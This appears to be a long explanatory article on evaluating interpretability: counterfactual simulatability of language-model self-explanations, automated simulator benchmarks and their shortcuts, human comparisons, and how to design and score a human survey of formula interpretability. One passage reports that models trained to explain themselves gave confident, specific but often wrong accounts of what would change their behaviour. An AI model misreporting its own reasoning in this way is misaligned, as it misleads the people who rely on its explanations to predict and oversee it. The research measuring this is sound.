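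*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates the idea with a model that is asked whether dolphins swim, answers yes, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. An observer would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, its explanation has misled the observer about how it answers, even though its answer about dolphins was correct.

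The procedure has four steps. The model answers a question and explains its answer. A language model writes related questions. An observer, either a person or another language model, reads the explanation and guesses the model's answers, leaving out any question that the explanation doesn't help with. The researchers then ask the model those questions and calculate two scores:

precision = share of the observer's guesses that match the model's answers

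generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions the observer could answer

Suppose the dolphin explanation leads the observer to expect "yes" for starfish, sharks, corals and eels, but the model answers yes only for sharks and eels. The explanation's precision is 50%, and if the four questions have an average similarity of 0.3, its generality is 0.7. If the model had only stated that dolphins swim because they have tails and flippers, the observer could have predicted the model's answers to fewer and more similar questions, probably with higher precision and lower generality. Researchers need both scores because explanations that cover almost nothing can still have high precision.

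Chen and colleagues found that explanations from the models they tested, including GPT-4, had low precision. Precision did not correlate with how plausible the explanations seemed, so training a model to give explanations people approve of may not make the model more predictable.

Unlike simulation gain, precision gives credit for predictions the observer would have got right without the explanation, such as that a model will say sharks swim. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, therefore tested observers with and without the explanation. The explanations were for answers that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 gave to yes-or-no questions requiring some general knowledge. The observers were two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the more capable GPT-4.1.

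On average, explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 30 percentage points and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15. It made little difference whether the explained model had written out its reasoning before answering or justified the answer afterwards. (In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the same two researchers found that written reasoning helped simulators much more than statements of which words had influenced the answer.)

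When the follow-up questions added background facts to the original question, GPT-4's written reasoning improved GPT-4.1's predictions by only one point, because those predictions were already 82% correct without it. When the questions changed a word such as "all" to "some", the reasoning improved predictions by 23 points. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look useful or useless by choosing different questions.

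Counterfactual simulatability is harder to measure when a model writes long answers. A person who reads that a news summary should include the key event can infer that a summary of an article about the Paris Olympics opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* extends the method to long answers and finds that explanations help more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones.

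*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested language models' explanations of their own unusual behaviour and mistakes. Five simulators, ranging from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript with or without the model's explanation and predicted how the model would respond to a changed prompt. The models' original explanations did not help, whether they came from a small model or a very large one. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate. According to the paper, the trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

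Unreliable claims in an explanation may help a weak simulator, whose own guesses are even less reliable, but a strong simulator does better by ignoring them. Whether such explanations count as helpful therefore depends on which simulator the researcher picks.

### Ranking explanation methods with ConSim

ConSim applies automated simulation to explanations based on concepts, which are patterns in a model's internal activity. Each concept is presented with the words that activate it most and a measure of its importance to the model's output. The models being explained classify texts, for example short biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment.

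The test has three phases. First, the simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class. It then studies 20 texts with the model's outputs, sometimes with explanations. Finally, it predicts the outputs for 20 new texts without explanations, which would leak the answers. Its score is:

simulation accuracy = predictions that match the model's output / all predictions

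Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers balanced the texts, so the model classifies half of them correctly and gets the other half wrong.

An accuracy of 70% on film reviews isn't directly comparable to 70% on ten professions, so Poché and colleagues treated each combination of data set, model and other settings as one vote on which explanation method was better. A method won against another if it had the higher accuracy in at least half of the settings they shared, with ties counting as half a win. Its final rank depended on how many methods it beat or equalled.

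The experiment covered 24,560 settings with GPT-4o mini as the simulator. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each text as a sum of concepts with no negative amounts, ranked first. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, both standard ways of compressing data, ranked below giving the simulator no explanation. Two versions of Gemini 1.5 produced similar rankings in a smaller comparison.

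When the simulator was given the real class names, however, explanations made no detectable difference to its accuracy. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o mini was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts, so they also ran the test with anonymous class names, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", for example. In that version, explanations clearly improved its accuracy.

### Simulators that don't need the explanation

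In September 2026, some of the same researchers and several new collaborators published a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They mostly used a newer simulator, Qwen 3.5 9B, and different models to explain. They got broadly the same ranking but concluded that the scores can be misleading.

In one version of the test, the simulator saw only the task description and the class names, with no examples of the model's outputs and no explanations. It still scored above 0.7 on several data sets.

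This is surprising because the model is wrong on half of the texts. A simulator that always gave the true label would match the model on every text it got right and none that it got wrong, for a score of 0.5. In general:

score = ½ × agreement on correct outputs + ½ × agreement on errors

The model is correct on half of the texts, so a simulator that matches all of its correct outputs reaches an agreement of only 0.5. To reach 0.7, it also has to match at least 40% of the model's errors, which adds the other 0.2. If it matched only 90% of the correct outputs, it would have to match half of the errors.

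The simulator had no information about these errors, so it presumably made many of the same mistakes for the same reasons. Some tests used groups of classes that the model often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. A surgeon's biography that mentions only general medical work could easily mislead both the model and the simulator. The task is easier on the IMDB film reviews, and there the simulators gave the true label almost every time, however much information they received about the model.

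Adding explanations changed few of the predictions. The replication added two types of explanation, word importance scores and written justifications, and three simulators, for a total of four. Explanations brought small gains over the same test without them for every simulator except Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers proposed that simulators rely mostly on prior knowledge of the task and that explanations have only a minor effect.

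Small gains alone don't prove this, because the explanations may not have been much use to anyone. The researchers therefore compared explanations that differed in content. For the class "dentist", a sparse autoencoder listed words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence in favour, while singular value decomposition listed words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against. Both methods had an average score of 0.712 across the tests on dentists, physicians and surgeons.

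This could mean that the simulator ignored the explanations, or that neither explanation added information it lacked. A language model already associates dentists with teeth, so an explanation showing that the classifier does too won't change the simulator's predictions. An explanation would be more useful if it revealed something unexpected, such as that the classifier labels anyone who mentions a university as a physician. The researchers say their evidence fits the shortcut hypothesis but does not establish that simulators ignore explanations.

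Explicitly telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when its own answer would differ, generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most with a set of online comments in which the simulator had to distinguish similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Simulators did worse on this set without explanations, which left more room for improvement.

### Why hiding the class names creates another shortcut

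Anonymous class names are supposed to prevent the simulator from using its own knowledge of the task. If the options are "Class_0" and "Class_1", it can't choose between them until it has learned from the examples and explanations what each one means.

But an explanation can reveal what a name like "Class_0" stands for. To demonstrate this, the 2026 team invented a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is just the name of a class. For example, it explains the output "Class_0" with the concept "surgeon". The simulator can then match Class_0 to surgeon and go back to classifying the biographies itself.

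This baseline beat every real explanation method in the anonymous tests. It contains only the information that the researchers had tried to hide, and nothing about how the classifier works. Part of the real methods' scores may come from the same information, since "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies a class almost as clearly as "dentist". Hiding class names inside the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms and related words would still reveal the classes.

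This casts doubt on the 2025 ranking, since the tests in which explanations made a clear difference were the anonymous ones. A method may have ranked highly because its concepts made the classes easy to identify.

Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the model's errors. If 80% of the test items are errors, a simulator that always gives the true label scores only 0.2 and must learn about the model to do much better. They also recommend a baseline that leaks the class names, because a method that can't beat it has not been shown to explain more than the names do. The tasks should be new or difficult enough that the simulator can't solve them from memory. Researchers should use several simulators, prefer the more capable ones, report each one's results separately, and repeat the test often enough to get reliable effect sizes.

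All the simulators in the replication were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. Larger ones might be better at following an instruction to imitate another classifier. They would also have learned more about most tasks, which could make the shortcut easier to take.

### Do automated scores agree with people?

Before researchers used language models as simulators, many evaluated explanations by their faithfulness, or how accurately they reflect the model's computation. In a typical test, researchers delete the pixels that an explanation marks as important and check whether the model's output changes. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin et al., 2022) investigated whether faithfulness scores predict how much an explanation helps people.

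Participants studied explanations of image classifiers and then guessed the classifiers' outputs. One classifier was biased, another did a task participants had no expertise in, and a third was tested on images it tended to misclassify. The usefulness of the explanations varied widely between the three situations, and faithfulness scores predicted it poorly.

In ConSim, by contrast, methods that did well on faithfulness metrics also tended to do well with the language model. The two studies used different explanations and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the correlation with faithfulness isn't evidence that ConSim's ranking would hold for people.

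ConSim's main evidence that language models can stand in for people is *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which gave seven language models the tasks from an existing user study by Celar and Byrne. The user study compared two types of explanation for an app's decisions about whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, or whether a chemical was safe. One type stated the cause of the decision, and the other described how a different input would have changed it. Participants rated how helpful 16 explanations were, then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases and said how confident they were.

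Bombassei De Bona and colleagues distinguish between reaching the same overall conclusions as people, such as that one type of explanation is more helpful, and giving the same answers case by case. The language models reproduced most of the original study's conclusions. How well they matched people depended on the model, whether it could see its earlier answers, and how much randomness the researchers allowed.

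This is encouraging for researchers who want to test a study design before recruiting people. It supports ConSim less strongly, because the study covered only two everyday types of explanation, neither of which used concepts extracted from a neural network. Some of the conclusions were also about ratings, which often don't reflect how well people can predict a model's output. The original study was already available, so its conclusions may have been in the language models' training data.

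Hong and Roth made a more direct comparison. They gave 28 volunteers, all students, a sample of the same questions they had given the two language models, using explanations by GPT-4. The volunteers first guessed GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions without an explanation and then with one. Here is how all three groups did with GPT-4's explanations:

| Simulator | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain in points | Gain if skipped questions were coin flips |
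|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 63% | 2 | 2 (could not skip) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 74% | 30 | about 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 72% | 17 | about 9 |

The fourth column exaggerates the difference between people and language models. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. Without explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about half of the questions and GPT-4.1 about two-thirds. With explanations, both answered more than 80%, so much of their improvement came from declining less often.

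The last column estimates what would have happened if the language models had flipped a coin whenever they declined to answer. It is approximate, partly because the published results contain impossible values (in one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 33% of the questions but got 36% of all questions right). Even after this adjustment, the explanations helped the language models several times as much as they helped people.

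The gain for people could also be due to chance. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on the gain is about five points either way. The volunteers saw the same questions again in the second round, so a little of the improvement may have come from more time to think. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

The volunteers' comments show how an explanation can mislead. One volunteer read that mail carriers have less dangerous jobs than some other workers, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail leading someone to abandon a correct guess. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the volunteer could apply directly to the follow-up question.

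Hong and Roth also checked whether people and language models gave the same answer to each question. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people about 60% of the time, both with and without explanations, and GPT-4.1 matched them about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin flips. GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with people was highest, at around 80%, when follow-up questions added background facts, but only 30% to 35% when they changed an assumption in the original question.

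Studies of individual network parts have found much closer agreement. GPT-5-mini almost always matched the annotators in *C²R*, and the visual similarity score by Zimmermann and colleagues closely followed people's results on image units. In those tasks, participants judge whether a text fits a description or whether pictures look alike, and most of the information they need is in front of them. Predicting a model's answer to a new question requires more guesswork, and people and language models appear to guess differently. A high match rate on the first kind of task is therefore weak evidence that the same simulator can replace people on the second.

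### Whether a more capable simulator is more like a person

A more capable simulator follows instructions better and makes fewer careless mistakes, which is a reason to prefer it. But it also has more information about most subjects than most people do, and it can refer to 20 examples while making a prediction, whereas some of Hase and Bansal's students struggled to remember what they had learned. It may therefore be able to use an explanation that is too long or technical for a person, and may gain nothing from one that would teach a person something.

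In Hong and Roth's results, GPT-4.1's gain was closer to people's than GPT-3.5 Turbo's was. GPT-4.1's individual answers matched people's less often, but the difference was about three percentage points and could easily be chance.

They attributed GPT-4.1's smaller gain to its better predictions without explanations, which left less room for improvement. This can't explain why people gained even less, because they had more room to improve. If GPT-4.1 had guessed at random instead of declining, it would have started at about 72%, compared with 61% for people. People seem to differ from both simulators in how they use explanations, so a simulator with the right level of ability may still not imitate them.

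*Would this change your answer?* found that the same trained explanations helped weak simulators and harmed strong ones, which makes the choice of simulator more important. The evaluation included no people, so it can't show whether they would respond more like the weak simulators or the strong ones. ConSim acknowledged in 2025 that it had no proof that people would produce the same ranking of explanation methods, and the same researchers' 2026 replication compared simulators only with one another.

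## How to design a survey of simulatability and decomposability

Language models don't predict other models' answers the way people do, so researchers still have to ask people to find out how well people understand a set of models. Suppose a research group wants to compare 40 formulas and score simulatability and decomposability separately, which the 2020 survey team did not do. Before writing any questions, the group has to decide who should answer them and what help respondents should have.

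### Purpose, population and tools

Who should answer the survey depends on how the scores will be used. If station managers will use the formulas to check rental forecasts by hand, mathematics students are the wrong respondents, because they will probably find sines and square roots easier than the managers do. If the scores will guide a search program with many kinds of users, the researchers need enough respondents with and without mathematical training to report each group separately, and should set a quota for each level of expertise before recruiting.

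A narrow population limits precision. If the group can reach only 30 station managers, a score of 70% on one question has a margin of error of about 16 points, no matter how many questions each manager answers. The group would then do better to compare five formulas thoroughly than forty superficially.

Participants should also have the tools the task requires. Most people, for example, need a calculator to find a cosine. Banning calculators makes sense only in a supervised session, because an online survey can't stop participants from using their phones. Online, it is safer to put a calculator on the page, so that everyone has the same one and the software can log who uses it.

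If the job has a time limit, such as the nurse's 30 seconds, respondents should work under the same limit and know about it. Otherwise the group can let people finish, record how long they take, and report the share who answered correctly within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. These shares will depend on whether the instructions stress speed or accuracy.

### Choosing the formulas and writing the questions

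Randomly generated formulas make it hard to find out what causes difficulty, because longer ones also tend to contain more functions and more nesting. The group can plan its 40 formulas to vary length and structure separately. For example, it could use five lengths, from about 5 to about 21 components, and four structures: arithmetic only, one sine or square root, two of these functions side by side, and two nested. That gives 20 combinations, with two formulas for each. The plan includes the long arithmetic formulas that the 2020 survey probably lacked, and the second formula for each combination shows whether a result is specific to the first.

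A simulatability question gives the inputs and asks for the output. For the bicycle formula, it might ask for the forecast on a wet Saturday at 12 degrees, with these options:

| Option | How someone would arrive at it |
|---|---|
| 61 | Correct: 40 + 36 − 25 + 10 |
| 86 | Ignoring the rain |
| 111 | Adding 25 for rain instead of subtracting it |
| 51 | Ignoring the weekend |

Each wrong option is the result of a specific mistake, so the wrong answers show where respondents went wrong. These options are also harder to eliminate. If the alternatives were 6, 610 and −61, respondents could pick 61 just because it looks like a sensible number of bikes. The best source of wrong options is a small pilot in which people type their own answers, since designers may not guess which mistakes people will make.

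A decomposability question should ask what a part of the model means in the application's terms. For the 3 in the bicycle formula, the correct option could be "the forecast rises by three rentals for each extra degree, if nothing else changes". Wrong options could be that rentals triple with each degree, that temperature accounts for 3% of rentals, or that temperature matters three times as much as rain. The 40 is the forecast for a dry weekday at zero degrees, and tempting wrong options are that it is the forecast for an average day or the lowest possible forecast. The wording should refer to the forecast, not to what makes people cycle, because a weight doesn't necessarily describe a cause.

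These questions need formulas with real variables, unlike the random formulas used in 2020. Some parts will still have no plain meaning. If the people who built a formula can't say what a cosine inside a sine stands for, a question about it has no right answer, and the group should record that part as not decomposable instead of asking about it.

Researchers can check whether their questions measure simulatability and decomposability separately by replacing the variable names with x1, x2 and x3 for a random half of a pilot sample. Scores on the decomposability questions should fall sharply in that half, while scores on the simulatability questions should hardly change, provided the instructions list the inputs under the new names. If the decomposability scores don't fall, people are answering those questions from the arithmetic alone.

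Before choosing variables, the group can also ask people how well they understand each one. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, present two questionnaires for this, one with eight items for numerical inputs and one with nine items for categorical inputs. They give the example of a loan refused because of "low character", an explanation that doesn't help an applicant who can't tell what "character" measures. Their literature review found that people want to know how a variable relates to their work and to the outcome, how it is measured, and what range its values take. A factor analysis, which groups items that people answer in similar ways, supported two factors in each questionnaire. The scores can help the group choose variables, but they don't measure whether anyone understands a weight or a calculation that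 uses those variables.

### Scoring the answers

When people type a number, the natural score is the absolute error:

absolute error = |person's answer − model's output|

An error of 1 on the wet Saturday suggests a slip in arithmetic, while an error of 25 suggests that the person forgot the rain. The group can compare formulas with different units by dividing each error by the standard deviation of that formula's outputs. It should report the median error, because one misplaced decimal point can dominate an average. Decomposability questions have no numerical error, so the group also needs the share of correct answers, which it can calculate for both proxies.

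With multiple-choice questions, some of the correct answers are lucky. Suppose a share c of people know the answer and everyone else picks at random from k options. The share correct is then p = c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for c gives the usual correction for guessing:

corrected score = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

If 55% of people choose correctly from four options, the score corrected for guessing is (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 40%. With two options, it is (0.55 − 0.5)/0.5 = 10%.

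The correction for guessing assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly. If they can rule out two of the four options, they will guess right half the time and the corrected score will be too high. If a wrong option is tempting, fewer than a quarter of those who don't know the answer will get it right, and the corrected score will be too low or even negative. A control group that answers the same questions without seeing the formula can reveal the first problem. If 45% of that group pick the right forecast, the options make the answer too easy to guess.

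Correcting for guessing also increases chance variation by a third with four options and doubles it with two, which is a reason to avoid yes-or-no questions. The group should also require an answer to every question, since an "I don't know" option would favour people who are willing to guess.

### Confidence as a separate result

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a 2021 survey of experiments, lists confidence in simulation among subjective measures of understanding and simulation itself among objective ones. The 2020 team multiplied the two measures. Suppose people answer 90% of questions about formula A correctly with 50% average confidence, and 50% of questions about formula B correctly with 90% average confidence. Both formulas score 0.45, even though a manager who uses A will waste some time double-checking right answers and a manager who uses B will confidently act on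 wrong ones.

Multiplying accuracy by confidence can also make a display look useful when it only reassures people. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations barely improved volunteers' accuracy but made them much more confident. If the confidence scale started at 1, the product would have risen from about 34% to 54%.

A survey can instead report calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. Respondents state the chance that their answer is right, from 25% (a blind guess among four options) to 100%. Researchers then group the answers by stated confidence and calculate the share correct in each group. If people are right 62% of the time when they say 90%, they are overconfident by 28 percentage points. A designer can use this gap to judge whether a formula needs a warning, which accuracy or confidence alone wouldn't show.

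According to *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), a gap between claimed and actual understanding is more likely for comprehension than for the ability to use an explanation. If so, people may be more overconfident on decomposability questions than on simulatability questions, so the group should calculate calibration separately for each.

### Ratings, choices and ready-made questionnaires

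The group may also want to know which formulas people think they understand. Ratings are quick to collect and can show that people find every formula confusing. But two people who find a formula equally clear may rate it 5 and 3 out of 7, and some people use only the middle of the scale. Paired choices avoid this problem because each person only says which of two formulas is clearer.

The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores. It gives each formula a strength s and assumes that:

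probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If 70% of people choose A over B, A is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 stronger than B. If 70% also choose B over C, A is about 1.69 stronger than C, and the model predicts that about 84% of people will choose A over C. The group can check this prediction against actual choices. A large mismatch would suggest that people judge different pairs by different standards, such as length for one pair and the presence of a sine for another.

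Because the model can predict comparisons that nobody made, respondents don't have to judge all 780 possible pairs of 40 formulas. But the strengths are only relative, since adding 10 to each one changes no prediction, so even the strongest formula may be incomprehensible. One rating question per formula can measure how understandable it is on an absolute scale. Respondents should also choose between formulas that they have just answered questions about, so that their choices reflect more than appearance and the researchers can compare each person's choices with their test scores.

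A comparative questionnaire can combine the two formats. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people compared two explanations of whether a product review was fake. One was a short text, and the other highlighted words in the review. People responded to 13 statements, such as that the explanation was easier to understand, on a five-point scale from "much better" for one explanation to "much better" for the other. The statements covered six qualities, including trust, satisfaction and mental effort. The answers show how strongly people prefer an explanation, but someone who simply likes one of them can favour it on every statement, so 13 similar answers from one person may express a single opinion.

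The best-known questionnaire for this purpose is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand a system. The version reproduced in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has eight statements, each rated on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The statements cover whether the person understands how the model works, whether the explanations are satisfactory, detailed and complete, and whether they help the person use the model, reach their goals, see how accurate the model is and judge when to trust it.

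Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped the only negative statement, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. The rest had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which means that people tended to respond to them consistently. The paper mentions no separate group of users for this calculation, so the alpha is probably based on the 35 people's opinions of the statements rather than anyone's satisfaction with an explanation.

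The team then tested whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. Experts had written the good versions, and the researchers had written sparse bad ones with irrelevant details and some errors. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.08). The printed test statistic, 0.455, would be far from significant, so it may be a misprint for 4.55. The average of 42.75 is also higher than 40, the maximum for eight five-point statements, so the volunteers must have used a different version of the scale.

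Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid, but their results support it at most as a measure of satisfaction, because they did not test whether satisfied people understood the explanations. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) describes quizzes about a model's predictions, errors and decision boundaries as an objective alternative. The survey group can use the scale to measure perceived interpretability, as long as it doesn't average the result with the test scores.

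*Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) compared answers to a new questionnaire with quantitative metrics. It reported that the questionnaire was valid and reliable, though agreement with the metrics is only as informative as the metrics themselves.

### Separating hard questions from weak respondents

If each person answers 16 of the 80 questions, some questions will by chance go to better mathematicians. Their formulas will then look easier than they are. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, corrects for this by estimating each question's difficulty and each person's ability together. The simplest is the Rasch model, which *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control* (2025) writes as:

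probability of a correct answer = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Someone with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The model has the same form as Bradley–Terry, but it compares a person with a question instead of one formula with another.

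The Rasch model assumes that nobody guesses and that every question separates strong from weak respondents equally well. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes a version without these assumptions:

probability of a correct answer = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The guessing parameter *g* is the chance of success for someone with very low ability. The discrimination parameter *a* is higher when a small difference in ability makes a big difference to the chance of success. *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010) uses discrimination and difficulty in the same way for a physics test. A formula question is worth checking if its *a* is near zero, because people with strong and weak overall scores get it right about equally often. Its wording may be unclear, or its official answer may be wrong.

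About 80 answers are too few to estimate all three numbers well for every question. The group can fix g at 0.25 for questions with four options and use the same a for every question. It shouldn't then apply the guessing correction too, because that would correct for guessing twice.

Differences between questions can be large. When Dinu and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, differences between individual listings outweighed almost every other effect they estimated. With only one question per formula for each proxy, the group can't tell an awkwardly worded question from a difficult formula. Asking two versions of each question, such as the same formula with different inputs, would make that possible, but the group would need more answers to compare them.

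### Do the two proxies measure one thing?

Convergent and discriminant correlations can show whether the group should report one score or two. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) explains the standard approach, which comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Tests of the same quality should correlate strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). Hoffman and colleagues used "discriminant validity" differently, to mean a scale's ability to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

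The group needs at least two formats for each proxy, because people who are good at multiple choice may do well on any multiple-choice test. For simulatability, it can use multiple choice and typed answers. For decomposability, it can use multiple choice and short written explanations, marked by two people who don't see each other's marks. Invented results might look like this:

| Tests compared | Correlation |
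|---|---|
| Simulatability: multiple choice and typed | 0.75 |
| Decomposability: multiple choice and written | 0.70 |
| Simulatability and decomposability, both multiple choice | 0.45 |
| Simulatability and decomposability, different formats | 0.35 |

These results would support separate scores, because measures of the same proxy in different formats correlate much more strongly than measures of different proxies. The gap between 0.45 and 0.35 would suggest that sharing a format raises the correlation slightly. If the last two correlations were also around 0.7, the group would have little reason to treat the proxies as different.

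Short tests are noisy, and noise lowers correlations. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.6, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.45 between them to 0.75. If both reliabilities were only 0.45, the corrected correlation would be 1, and the tests could be noisy measures of the same ability. Researchers therefore need to estimate reliability before concluding that the proxies differ, for example by giving some people a second test a week later.

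In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) rejected four automatic measures of explanations for low reliability, then tested the validity of the others. They cite a correlation of 0.9 between repeated measurements as the usual minimum. A survey with eight questions per person is unlikely to reach this, so the group should avoid ranking individuals. It can instead fit item response models with one ability and with two, and compare how well they predict the answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes models with several abilities, using the example of someone who recognises people by face and by voice.

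People who answer one kind of question well may also answer the other well simply because they know more mathematics, even if different formulas are hard on each. When the 2020 team pooled the answers, it had to assume that the same formulas are hard on both proxies. To test this assumption, the group should correlate the 40 formulas' difficulties on the two proxies. An observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.7, which would rule out identical or unrelated rankings but wouldn't measure the overlap precisely.

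### How many answers to collect

The approximate 95% margin of error for a share p based on n answers is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 2020 team accepted as few as ten answers for a set of formulas. If half of ten answers are correct, the 95% margin of error is 31 points either way, so the true share of correct answers could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Reducing the margin to 10 points when 70% are correct requires 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81 answers.

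A survey of 40 formulas with one question per proxy has 80 questions. Collecting 81 answers to each question requires 6,480 answers, or 405 people answering 16 questions each. That is only about 70 more people than took part in the 2020 survey, but each person answers twice as many questions, and the survey covers far fewer formulas.

Those figures apply to the uncorrected share. Correcting for guessing widens the margin by a third, to about 13 points. To keep it at 10 points, the group would need 144 answers per question, or 720 people. To report experts and beginners separately, it would need a full sample of each. If the scores for two formulas each have a margin of 10 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 14.

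Researchers should assign questions from prepared lists so that each question gets the same number of answers. If the software drew questions at random, some would get around 60 answers and others around 100. Each person should see 16 formulas, eight for each proxy, in random order. The formulas should all be different, because someone who has just calculated a formula's output will find the next question about it easier.

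### Piloting, checks and pre-registration

A pilot with 20 or 30 people is enough to find unclear wording, wrong options that nobody chooses, and questions that take far longer than expected. Some participants should think aloud while they answer, because a correct answer doesn't show whether the person used the formula or eliminated the other options.

Checks at the start should test whether people understood the instructions, not whether they are good at formulas. For example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question before their experiment about how many features the model used. A screening test like the one Lage and colleagues used would exclude the people whose difficulties the formula survey is supposed to measure. The group still has to allow for some exclusions. The fake-review study dropped 26 of 192 people for failing attention checks, and at that rate the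 group would have to recruit about 470 to keep 405.

Pre-registration means publishing the predictions, exclusions and main analysis before collecting data. Otherwise, researchers can try several ways of scoring the answers and report the one that gives the clearest result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted that people would simulate the small visible model best. They predicted only that the groups would differ in how well they corrected the model's mistakes, because they could think of reasons for either direction. They later checked their first two experiments for signs of information overload, and said that they had not registered this analysis. The formula group should register its time limit, its correction for guessing and the correlation below which it will report two scores.

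### Answers written by AI

A respondent can paste a formula into a chatbot and get the output in seconds. This is a bigger problem for a survey that measures difficulty than for one that measures opinions, because people are most likely to seek help with the hardest questions. Suppose 40% of people can answer a question about a hard formula and 90% can answer one about an easy formula. If a random 20% of respondents use a chatbot for the hard question and a random 2% use one for the easy question, and the chatbot is always right, the scores become 52% and about 90%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 38, so the hard formula looks more interpretable than it is.

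In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could pass as a survey respondent. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he did not show that such agents could remain undetected in a managed panel. They distinguish people who use a language model for some answers, AI agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a recruitment company's panel without human involvement. One of the reply's five authors works for the recruitment company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

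Estimates of how common AI answers are differ widely, partly because they count different things. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected AI agents in 11–16% of responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer from each of the other nine platforms, and the detected responses looked more like older bots than language models. It also found evidence that people were using language models for help, particularly on open-ended or difficult questions, which is a greater danger for a formula survey than AI agents are.

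According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific funded that study and supplied its detector. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outside researchers can't verify this because they have no access to the detector.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. This suggests that false alarms explain only a small part of the higher online failure rates, unless online participants are less attentive than people in a supervised room.

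Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for people using chatbots in a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted in an answer to every open question. By this standard, 8% of respondents on Prolific used a language model, compared with 84% on Mechanical Turk. They had no independent way of confirming who had used one. They then tested several defences:

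| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking people on Prolific not to use AI | No use detected among 50 people, compared with 4 of 50 without the request |
| Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk | At least 27.5% may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers |
| Comprehension question | 67% of suspected users answered correctly, compared with 91% of others |
| Looking for very fast responses | No help, since suspected users took longer if anything |

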